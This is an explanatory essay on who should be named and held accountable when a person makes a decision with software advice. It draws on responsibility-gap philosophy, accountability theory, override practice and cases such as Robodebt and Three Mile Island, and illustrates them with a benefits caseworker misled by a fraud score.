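# Named-person accountability for algorithm-assisted decisions and the right to override system advice

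## What does it mean to name a person for an algorithm-assisted decision?

An algorithm-assisted decision is one that a person makes about a case after receiving a score, ranking or recommendation from software. Public agencies, hospitals, banks and courts make such decisions. Many institutions have kept an older requirement that an identifiable individual makes the decision, signs it, answers for it afterwards and may reject the advice. That individual, rather than a role, committee or organisation, is the named decision-maker.

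Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim for housing support. She sees a fraud-risk score of 82 out of 100 and a recommendation to suspend payment, next to the payslips and the tenancy agreement. An outside firm built the model, her agency bought it, and a manager set it to recommend suspension for scores above 75. She spends six minutes on the file, suspends the payment and signs. Eight weeks later, when the claimant is behind on his rent, it emerges that he had committed no fraud. The software had matched his claim to the tax record of another man with the same name.

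### The senses of "responsible"

Whether the caseworker is responsible for the unpaid rent depends on what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of the word in the 1960s, and in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt his list to cases that involve machine learning. They separate causing an outcome, having a duty because of one's role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Each has its own conditions, so a person can be responsible in some senses and not in others.

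Causation alone does not single out one actor, because the test for it is easy to meet. An actor counts as a cause if their conduct was a necessary element in some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The caseworker meets this test, since the payment would have continued if she had not signed. So do the manager who chose the threshold and the firm whose software confused two men.

She also had a duty to decide the claim, because that was her job. Porter and colleagues add some tests for whether a duty is reasonable to give someone: it should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support the person has, and free of conflict with their other duties. If the agency wants sixty files closed a day and a careful check of every one, the caseworker's duty fails the last two tests.

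Blame takes more. On their account a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she caused it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of some standard of care. So the details of the file matter a good deal. If the tax record on her screen showed the wrong date of birth, she could have caught the error and probably deserves some blame. If she saw only the number 82, blame looks much less fair, though one might still ask why she did not telephone the claimant. (Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine is involved in a harm and no person meets the conditions for blame. Whether such gaps exist is a separate dispute.)

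An employer can owe damages for a wrong its employee committed, even if the employer is not to blame. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, but that seems slightly too strong as a general rule. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible who made no causal contribution. If the claimant wins money, the agency will most likely pay it, not the caseworker.

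*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, illustrates the last of these, having to answer, with a damaged car. A man tells his neighbour that he drove into her parked car and badly dented it. She should not blame him straight away, but she can expect an explanation, and she can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He may offer a justification (he swerved to avoid a child) or an excuse (the steering failed, although he maintained the car properly). Either one averts blame, but by giving it he concedes that he had something to answer for. Having to answer creates a presumption of blame that a good answer can defeat.

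The caseworker is in the same position as the neighbour. "I had no way to see that the records belonged to different men" is an excuse, and someone must now judge whether it is good enough. Her signature established in advance that the decision was hers and that she would have to explain it. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could see and do on the day, so her signature could not settle that in advance.

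### Accountability needs somebody who asks

Much of the later literature borrows its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor, such as a caseworker, and a "forum", such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and they include the forum's power to block or amend the decision. The actor need not actually suffer consequences, but Bovens insists that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.

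On this definition, a signature is a small part of accountability. If no supervisor reopens a signed file and no claimant can appeal, the agency has a name on record, but the named person is accountable to no one. The opposite problem, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, occurs when different forums apply different standards to the same conduct. The caseworker's supervisor may look at how many files she closed, an appeal tribunal at the evidence, and an internal auditor at whether she completed the form, so she can satisfy one and fail another.

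Answerability, one part of accountability, means being able and obliged to give reasons. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, compared the many taxonomies of accountability and found some version of answerability at the core of each. Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, point out that there are different kinds of reasons. "The software gave a score of 82" is a description. "The score rose because two income records disagreed" is a causal explanation. "Suspending was right because the claimant had ignored two requests for payslips" is a justification, and only it would give the claimant a reason why he ought to have lost his money. Techniques for making models explainable help people with descriptions and, approximately, with causes, but a person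 still has to provide the justification.

The same paper observes that one person may have to explain a decision while another faces the consequences. An engineer from the software firm might have to tell a tribunal how the records were mixed up, while the caseworker is reprimanded.

### Why institutions want a name

*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, argued that computerisation was eroding accountability. It described four barriers, the first of which, "many hands", best explains why an institution would want one person's name on a decision. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the argument. When many people contribute to a system that does harm, it is hard to tell who is to blame, partly because the most visible and immediate cause is often some distance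 from the relevant decision.

Harm caused by software is hard to trace to one person because no one person controls all the choices made in developing it. Separate teams write separate modules, and programs depend on other programs and on hardware that may itself be faulty. Machine learning can involve still more people. Different people may frame the problem, pick the data, train the model and monitor it, and they often start from a model that another company trained for general use. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through all this as a hard but solvable technical problem.

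The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) says the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the design and poor follow-up of accident reports. The engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person, because each person's failings might not have killed anyone without the failings of the others.

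The benefits claimant faces a milder version of this. To find out who wronged him, he would have to work through a software vendor, a data supplier, a purchasing department and the manager who chose 75. With the caseworker's name on the letter, he at least knows whom to ask first. But the caseworker is the kind of visible, immediate cause Nissenbaum warned about, and if everyone stops with her, the people who made the more important choices never have to explain them.

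### Whose name, and for what

An agency could put names in other places. Bovens, writing about public bodies in general, describes several strategies a forum can use to deal with the problem of many hands, which correspond fairly well to the agency's options.

It can name an individual for each case, as with the caseworker. Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate strategy because it judges people on their actual contribution rather than their formal position. That argument supports case-by-case signatures only if someone then examines the contribution. A signature by itself records only the caseworker's formal position as the last person to handle the file.

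An agency can name a senior person for the whole system, such as a director who answers for the model's purchase, threshold and error rate. This follows the usual chain of command and covers choices that no caseworker made. But the director cannot say why a particular claimant lost his payment, and she may be blamed for things she never saw. The agency can instead name only itself, though then no individual has to explain anything. Legal forums often take this route because a court can order the agency to pay without working out which official did what.

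An agency can do all of these at once, with the caseworker answering for the decision, the director for the system and the agency for the damages. The problem in practice may simply be that nobody is responsible for some part of the process, rather than that the agency chose the wrong level. *What's my role?* lists "unassigned" among the ways responsibility can fail, and this describes the threshold if the caseworker signs for claims but nobody signs for the threshold.

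Defenders of naming a person for each decision can point to professions in which signatures have long worked tolerably well. Comparing those professions with algorithm-assisted decisions is useful mainly for showing how the two differ.

| Who signs | What the signature covers | Who can question it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | An operation the surgeon performed or supervised | Hospital, disciplinary tribunal, courts | Loss of licence, damages |
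| Judge | A ruling and the reasons for it | A higher court | Reversal; the judge seldom suffers personally |
| Auditor | An opinion on accounts that the company drew up | Regulator, courts | Fines, a ban from practice, damages |
| Engineer | A design the engineer drew or directed | Licensing board, courts | Loss of licence, damages |
| Caseworker | A decision on one claim, taken with a score that others produced | Supervisor, appeal tribunal | Reversal, discipline |

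A judge must give reasons but is rarely penalized for being wrong. For a surgeon, the signature starts an inquiry rather than replacing one. As Bovens notes of physicians generally, a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish exactly how far the individual's own performance met professional standards. The auditor is closest to the caseworker, because both sign for something that rests on other people's work. But an auditor can demand documents, test the figures and refuse to give a clean opinion, and an engineer who seals a subordinate's drawing could have ordered changes to it. The caseworker has six minutes and no say over the model, though on paper she has the right to disagree with it.

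### The power to override

An override is a decision by an authorised person that departs from the system's recommendation. The caseworker overrides the system if she pays the claim despite the score, or if she suspends a claim that the software had cleared. A staff manual can grant this power in one line, but to use it she needs information that helps her judge whether the score is right, time to look at it, authority that her managers respect in practice, and some assurance that she will not suffer for disagreeing.

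*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes cases in which people had the formal power to override a system but lacked it in practice. In one case, Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each would get. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

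Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, failed somewhat differently. The system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and, according to the EDPS, had the theoretical power and the understanding to override them. But management set targets that rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. These brief accounts of complicated cases do not establish how common such arrangements are, but they give reason to doubt that a rule permitting overrides means anyone could make one in practice.

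The override rate is the share of recommendations that the people receiving them reject or change. Suppose the software processes 1,000 claims and recommends suspending 50 and paying the rest. The caseworker follows every recommendation except for 10 claims, which she pays against advice. Her override rate is 20% of the recommended suspensions, or 1% of all recommendations, so a reported rate means little without its denominator. Neither figure measures whether she was right. Her rate could be low because the advice is excellent, or because she has no time to read the files or is afraid of her manager.

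A low rate may also reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or miss what it misses, instead of checking for oneself. The caseworker shows this bias if she suspends a claim because it scored 82 when payslips in the file would have settled the matter, or accepts a forged tenancy agreement because the score was 12. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses "automation bias" for relying too little on a system, but ignoring an alarm and obeying a false one call for different remedies, so it is clearer to keep the term for relying too much. Following advice is not in itself a bias, and the caseworker may do well to follow the score if it is more reliable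 than she is.

Suppose, finally, that the claimant appeals and the caseworker has to answer for what she did. On the comprehension account, she can be accountable for the suspension only if she understood enough to give and defend its reasons. On the compliance account, she discharges her accountability by following the prescribed procedure and recording that she did. Each label covers a family of views, and neither is the name of an established school. If the procedure told her to open the listed documents, note the score and choose an option, and she did all that in her six minutes, she has done everything the compliance account requires. On the comprehension account, she still owes the claimant a reason, and she may have none to give except that the score was 82.

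## Does putting a name on a decision make that person responsible for it?

Signing obliges the caseworker to explain the suspension, but it gives her no new knowledge or control. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone meets the conditions for blame when a learning machine contributes to a harm. If nobody does, an institution that puts a name on each decision is either blaming an innocent person or doing something other than assigning blame.

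### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the argument its usual form. It runs roughly as follows.

1. It is just to hold someone responsible only if she had control over her behaviour and its consequences. That requires her to know the particular facts surrounding her action, and to be able to choose freely among alternatives in the light of them.
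2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control, because the manual specifies how the machine will behave. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible instead.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. For some of what these machines do, therefore, nobody has enough control for it to be just to hold them responsible.
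5. Society will go on using the machines anyway, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and automated medical diagnosis.

Matthias concludes that society needs a new way to deal with the responsibility gap if it wants to avoid blaming people for things they could not control. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but it had no way to predict that half-hour wait.

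The first premise is fairly standard and resembles the conditions for blame that Porter and colleagues set out. The third is more doubtful, because although nobody could have predicted that the lift would strand this executive, the manufacturer could have predicted that it would occasionally strand someone, and perhaps how often. Matthias argues in a footnote that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not help with the question of responsibility, because it does not guarantee against errors.

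But it seems that someone can be to blame for a harm without knowing who will suffer it. A drug company cannot tell which patient will have a fatal reaction, but it is to blame for the deaths if its trials showed that one in a hundred patients would have one and it sold the drug without a warning. Knowing the rate is enough for blame if the rate was unacceptable or the company hid it. Similarly, the manager who set the fraud threshold at 75 might be to blame for the claimant's lost payment without having heard of the claimant. On this view, a gap in responsibility remains only where someone took proper care to find out the error rate and reasonably accepted it, but a person was harmed anyway.

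Matthias also considered having a human expert check the machine's output and take responsibility for it, using the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. He called this solution trivial but rejected it because the program was meant for places with no expert. He argued that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert beside it. This is wrong as a general claim, because plenty of software now advises experts who are on site, like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

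But his better reason for doubting the solution is that a person cannot supervise a machine that has more information than she does. The software in the benefits office compared tax records, and if the caseworker saw only the number 82, she was there but couldn't check anything.

### Is there really a gap?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts those who have replied to Matthias into people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept that they exist without much concern, and people who accept that they exist and worry about them.

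Tigard (2021) is one of the doubters. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. His argument has some merit. People respond to wrongdoing in many ways besides blame, such as demanding changes or withdrawing their trust, and an agency can respond to software in similar ways by retraining it or switching it off. But correcting a model is different from blaming it, and the claimant might reasonably feel that he is still owed an apology.

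A more convincing denial, to my mind, would not stretch the idea of responsibility at all.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that when a harm involves an autonomous machine, either no one is to blame or the blame is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, developers, manufacturers or regulators. Whether they are to blame depends on whether they built the machine so that its risks are morally acceptable. This fits the drug company well, and it also fits the manager who chose the threshold.

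Peter Königs (2022) takes the middle position. He accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks they need not concern us much, because they can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. A manufacturer, programmer or operator who is negligent is still to blame, so they still have a reason to take care.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that it is incoherent to accept that there is a responsibility gap but deny that it is a problem, because responsibility is a good thing and a gap is a lack of it. He adds that no one can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot will do, so carelessness is the wrong thing to look for.

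Neither point weakens Königs's argument much where software only advises. Matthias describes a harmless sort of gap. In his example, a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Champagne uses "autonomy" to mean something close to free will. He says that nobody has yet built a robot that has it, and a program that returns the number 82 certainly lacks it.

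Königs's position that careless people remain blameworthy has a practical weakness, because those people are hard to find among a vendor, a data supplier and a purchasing department. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be (2025)* proposes replacing the single concept of a responsibility gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The claimant's difficulty is epistemic, meaning to do with knowledge, because somebody may well be to blame for his lost payment but he has no way of finding out who.

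A few philosophers would deliberately keep some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that these gaps are sometimes welcome, because machines could relieve people of choices in which every option is bad. Deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed might be such a choice. The argument doesn't apply to suspending the claimant's payment, because he had committed no fraud and should have been paid.

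### Can someone accept the blame in advance?

In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that if nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, someone could volunteer to be. They argued that a military commander can, and should, agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for any harm the weapons under her command cause. She would then have a strong reason not to deploy weapons she did not trust. Champagne still thinks the pressure must come before release, because afterwards developers can point out that nothing they did caused the robot's particular act.

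Maximilian Kiener (2025) disagrees about what the volunteer takes on. His book, which develops ideas he first published in 2022, defends what he calls strict moral answerability, a duty to answer for a harm even without being at fault. He approaches it through a familiar philosophical example in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but most people would think badly of him if he said so and drove on.

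Kiener also argues that taking responsibility may be a normative power, an ability to change what people owe each other simply by choosing to, as people do when they promise or consent. A person could use this power before or after a harm. For example, the director of the benefits agency could tell the claimant that she would answer for what had happened to him, even though she had never seen his file.

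To test these views, suppose the caseworker had signed a statement on her first morning accepting blame for every mistake the software made. She would still have six minutes and the same screen when she reached the claimant's file, so signing would not help her catch an error she would otherwise have been unable to catch. Similarly, if a mother offered to serve her son's prison sentence and the court accepted, her consent might weaken her complaint against the court, but it would not make her guilty of his crime.

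Consent creates duties much more readily. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank money if the friend stops paying, even though she has never missed a payment herself. Similarly, a person can take on a duty to explain a decision, or to compensate those it harms, without having done anything wrong. This supports Kiener's view over Champagne and Tonkens's.

Accepting responsibility can still lead to blame indirectly. If the caseworker promised to telephone claimants before suspending them and did not, she is to blame for breaking that promise. She might also deserve some blame for agreeing to sign decisions she knew she could not check, at least if she was free to refuse. A caseworker who refuses to sign may lose her job, so her agreement counts for less than that of a commander, who can probably keep a weapon out of a battle.

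### Blame and compensation

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates the question of who is to blame from that of who must compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions require different information and that neither answer follows from the other.

In the benefits case, a tribunal deciding whether the caseworker is to blame must find out what was on her screen, how much time she had and what a reasonable caseworker would have done. Deciding whether the agency should compensate the claimant may require knowing only that it wrongly stopped his payment and what he lost as a result. The agency could even promise in advance to compensate everyone in his position, and keep that promise without anyone understanding how the software confused two men.

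Cooper and colleagues draw a related distinction between a party who answers for a harm and one who compensates for it. They warn that when it is unclear who is accountable, people will treat harms from algorithmic systems as accidents and leave the victims to bear the "bad luck". One remedy they discuss for harms that many people contribute to is strict liability, under which a party must pay whether or not it was at fault. The claimant would get his rent without anyone first having to establish who was to blame.

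A caseworker's signature is not much use for this purpose, since the agency can pay him whether or not she signed.

### What must be true of at least one person

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) asked how to design a system so that somebody is responsible for what it does. Their account of meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition concerns the people themselves.

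Philosophers speak of tracing when responsibility for a later act comes from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no real control at the moment he hits a cyclist, but he had control when he decided to drink before driving, so he is still to blame. For a machine, the tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using it

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
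- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her morally responsible for those effects because of her role.

The same person has to meet both requirements, but she doesn't have to be the last one to handle the file. The caseworker probably fails the first, since nobody told her how the software matched records. The director might meet both, if she read the test results before buying the model and knew that she would have to answer for its failures. In that case the agency meets the condition, but the letter should name the director instead of the caseworker.

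It could also fail the condition even with many well-meaning people involved. Suppose an engineer at the software firm knows that the program confuses people who share a name, but doesn't know that anyone would hold him responsible for a suspended payment in another city. The director accepts responsibility for the program but has no access to the test results. Each meets only half of the condition. An agency could fix this before buying the program by requiring the engineer to report his findings to the director.

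Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, concludes that AI leaves no gap in culpability but does leave gaps in accountability and in active responsibility, roughly the duty to prevent harm. That plausibly describes this agency. A determined investigator could probably find somebody to blame afterwards, but nobody had the job of asking beforehand how often the software confused two people.

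### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to naming a person is that she may take the blame for other people's failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The blame falls on the nearest human operator, which protects the technological system and the people behind it.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out to show that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

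Meanwhile another instrument led the operators to think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. More than a hundred alarms were going off. About half of the reactor core melted.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the operators' actions were the main reason a minor incident became serious. But it also found poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. Operators at another plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had made nearly the same mistake 18 months earlier, and nobody had warned the Three Mile Island crew. "Operator error" accurately describes what the crew did, but it leaves out the people who designed the control room and those who failed to pass on the warning.

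Like the operators, the caseworker relied on an indicator that did not mean what she thought, and she was the last person who could have prevented the harm. A signature adds to the danger of scapegoating because it identifies the nearest human before anything goes wrong. Still, the case does not show that operators are always innocent or that naming someone always produces a scapegoat. A caseworker who ignored a wrong date of birth on her screen would deserve some of the blame, though perhaps not all of it.

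An organisation can also benefit from a human decision-maker without blaming her. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a 2023 lawsuit by families of deceased patients against the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing.

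UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool served only as a clinical guide and never made coverage determinations. These are competing claims in a lawsuit, so they do not establish what happened. The company's defence is a good one if the people who make the determinations use their own judgment, but if they routinely approve whatever the tool suggests, it is a guide mostly in name.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human, much as greenwashing makes a product look environmentally friendly. It cites Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". In Green's account, the human's presence makes it easier for the agency to avoid answering for the system, although most people expect a named decision-maker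 to ensure that someone does.

### What is the person there to do?

One way to avoid this is to decide what the person is for before involving her. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that regulators often skip this step. They define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision. They also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, as if the combination would simply have the strengths of both.

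They distinguish nine roles a human might have. The table applies them to the benefits office, and its last column roughly describes what each would require there.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What the caseworker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, allow for unusual circumstances, reduce bias | Independent information, time, power to change the result |
| Resilience | Act as a backup, or stop the system in an emergency | A way to stop it, and practice in doing so |
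| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Reasons she can honestly give |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Contact with the claimant |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | A name on the file |
| Stand-in | Show that humans or human values are involved | To be present |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A step that takes time |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A job |
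| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Knowledge of the system and patience |

A person can be accountable, in the thin sense that she can be blamed, without being able to correct errors. To correct them, she needs the tax records, time to compare them and managers who let her reject the score. If an agency cut her time with each file from sixty minutes to six, she could no longer do this, but she would be just as easy to reprimand.

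An agency can test which of the two it has by planting files with known errors and counting how many she catches. If she catches almost none because the screen hides the evidence, removing her would change little except whom the agency reprimands. The remedy might be a better screen or an automatic check of dates of birth, rather than a warning to caseworkers to be more careful.

The same person can be responsible for catching errors and for answering for them if she has real control over the decision. A surgeon can notice and correct a mistake during an operation, and the hospital can fairly ask her to explain if she does not. The problem arises when an institution justifies a post by saying its holder will catch errors, then leaves her to take the blame without giving her the means to catch them.

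### A record of who decided and who objected

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a way of naming people that is meant to avoid making scapegoats of them. Their paper, from October 2026, is mainly about the laboratories that build the most advanced AI systems, but they want the same record in banks, hospitals and ministries. (They also want a register with a named owner for every AI agent.) Each consequential decision would have an identifiable owner, and someone would have to create a record of it before anyone acted. The record covers five stages:

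1. who supplied the evidence;
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
3. who decided;
4. whether anyone could still stop the decision and undo it;
5. what happened afterwards.

The paper says this must include earlier decisions that made the final one almost inevitable. For the benefits agency, the most useful record might therefore be the one for the threshold. It would name the manager who chose 75, list the tests he relied on and include any objection from a statistician who thought 75 too low. The claimant's tribunal could then examine how the threshold was set as well as what the caseworker did in six minutes.

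The public would see only that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. An independent supervisor would read the whole record and keep the challengers' names confidential, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. The record would name anyone who overrode a warning, without that confidentiality. This difference is sensible because the person with the power to decide usually has less to fear from a disagreement than the person who objects.

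Rosenbacke and colleagues say a laboratory could start keeping records immediately and on its own, while the supervisor would get its powers later, by contract. Until then, the laboratory would presumably hold the challengers' names itself, which is a problem because a junior employee might reasonably fear her own employer most.

A public review would follow any serious harm or credible sign that the process had failed. Reviewers would judge the decision, not its outcome, by asking whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. A decision-maker whose reasonable decision turned out badly could use the record as a defence, but one who ignored a warning without giving a written reason would have no defence.

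The paper's reason for this rule is that judging surgeons by outcomes encourages them to keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. The rule also fits the conditions for blame, since it concerns what the person could have known and done at the time. But someone could satisfy reviewers on all four questions and still make a foolish decision. She might disclose the evidence, admit the uncertainty and answer the warning with a bad argument. To avoid rewarding people merely for good paperwork, reviewers would also have to judge the reasons given.

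Rosenbacke and colleagues answer the scapegoat objection by saying that the name is meant to prevent a committee from obscuring who made a decision, not to hold one person responsible for an institution's failure. The record would preserve the evidence, the objections and the lines of authority, and the review would examine the conditions in which the person decided. If such a record had existed for the control room at Three Mile Island, investigators could have asked the person named in it why the light showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

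This is better than an answer based on a signature alone, but it is incomplete. The public summary would name the decision-maker and describe the bad outcome but leave out most of the evidence that might excuse her. A journalist could easily make her a scapegoat before the review finished. The paper acknowledges that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, and that complex failures cannot always be traced to one decision or person.

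The proposal is also untested. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with theories of governance and fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee and the two keys needed to launch a nuclear weapon, but they acknowledge that neither the theories nor the analogies show that it would work. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

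## Must the named person understand the advice, or is following the procedure enough?

The caseworker followed the manual but can offer the appeal tribunal only the score. This satisfies the compliance account but not the comprehension account. Their relative plausibility depends partly on what "understanding the advice" would require of her.

### The case for requiring comprehension

Answering for a decision means giving reasons that justify it, and a person cannot give reasons she does not have. If the caseworker learns during the appeal that the claimant had ignored two letters, the suspension may prove defensible, but she did not suspend him because of them. To judge her conduct, a tribunal needs the reasons she had when she signed.

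Baum and colleagues make a related argument about blame in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022). They argue that an institution often needs someone directly responsible for the particular decision to close a responsibility gap. Because responsibility depends on knowledge, that person must have access to an explanation of the software's recommendation. They think explanations that give reasons are especially suitable.

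The reason is clearest when the person and the software disagree. Suppose the payslips look genuine to the caseworker but the score is 82. She cannot tell whether the score already takes the payslips into account, so she has no sensible way to combine it with her own judgment and can only pick one. If the screen showed that tax records listed a second employer in another city, she could check those records and might notice the wrong date of birth.

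### The case for compliance

A good procedure reflects a lot of understanding, though the caseworker following it may not share that understanding. People who have studied thousands of claims can work out which documents usually settle a question and write this down for a newcomer who could not have worked it out herself. Relying on them may be better than relying on the separate judgments of three hundred caseworkers.

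Compliance is also much easier to check than understanding. A supervisor can see from the file whether a caseworker asked for payslips, but not what she understood. If everyone follows the same steps, two claimants with the same records should get the same result whoever is on duty. The procedure protects the caseworker from a manager who decides afterwards that she should have known better. It also protects the claimant, who can win his appeal by pointing to a missing step without proving what the caseworker understood.

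Professionals already rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses several philosophers who apply this point to software. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so there is little reason to hold software to a higher standard. If doctors chose a less accurate program because they could explain it, some patients would go undiagnosed.

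Durán and Jongsma (2021) similarly hold that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose if a reliable process produced it. By their standard, a good test score is not enough to make a process reliable. A program that inferred criminality from photographs of faces might score well, but it would not count as reliable because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

This is a strong argument for using accurate tools, but a weaker one for the compliance account. A doctor who cannot explain how aspirin works still knows that it works, what dose to give, who should avoid it and why her patient needs it. A doctor who knew none of this and prescribed whatever the system recommended would have followed a procedure but could not answer for the prescription.

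Buijsman objects that accurate software does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person decides whether to follow it. He cites an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The software was right 86% of the time, but people who saw its advice got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people without it. When people who saw the advice disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

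Buijsman accepts that if people make better decisions with an opaque system, outcomes give no reason to reject it. But a claimant can accept every fact in his file and still dispute the reasoning, and he cannot do that until someone tells him what it was.

### What is there to understand?

The caseworker might understand any of these things without the others:

- **The model's internals:** how the software turns its inputs into a score.
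- **Its reliability and limits:** how often it is wrong, and in what sort of case.
- **The reasons in this case:** what evidence about this claimant supports suspending his payment.
- **The decision and its stakes:** what else she could do, and what happens to him if she is wrong.

The named person does not need to know how the software works internally. If an engineer told her that it averaged the votes of 400 decision trees, she would be no better able to justify the suspension.

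Knowing how reliable the software is helps the caseworker more, but a single figure can mislead. Suppose 40 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent. The software recommends suspending 50 claims, of which 30 are fraudulent and 20 are honest, and it misses the other 10 frauds. It has classified 970 claims correctly, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy, yet two in five of the software's recommended suspensions are wrong. She needs to know that error rate and where the mistakes cluster. If most of the 20 honest claimants share a name with someone else, she has good reason to check the date of birth when a claimant has a common surname.

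Other people may know about a flaw in the software that the caseworker never hears about. Suppose the vendor's engineers report that the software confuses people with the same name when a date of birth is missing. The purchasing department writes in its summary that matching is "generally reliable", and the caseworker sees 82 on her screen. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this sort of loss "qualification attrition" and notes that it can happen without any one person making an obvious mistake.

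Hill offers a theory without data. It implies that a person may be reasonably well placed to authorise a decision made with an opaque system if she receives information about the system's limits and test results in a form she can use. Without that, she may be badly placed even if the system is explainable.

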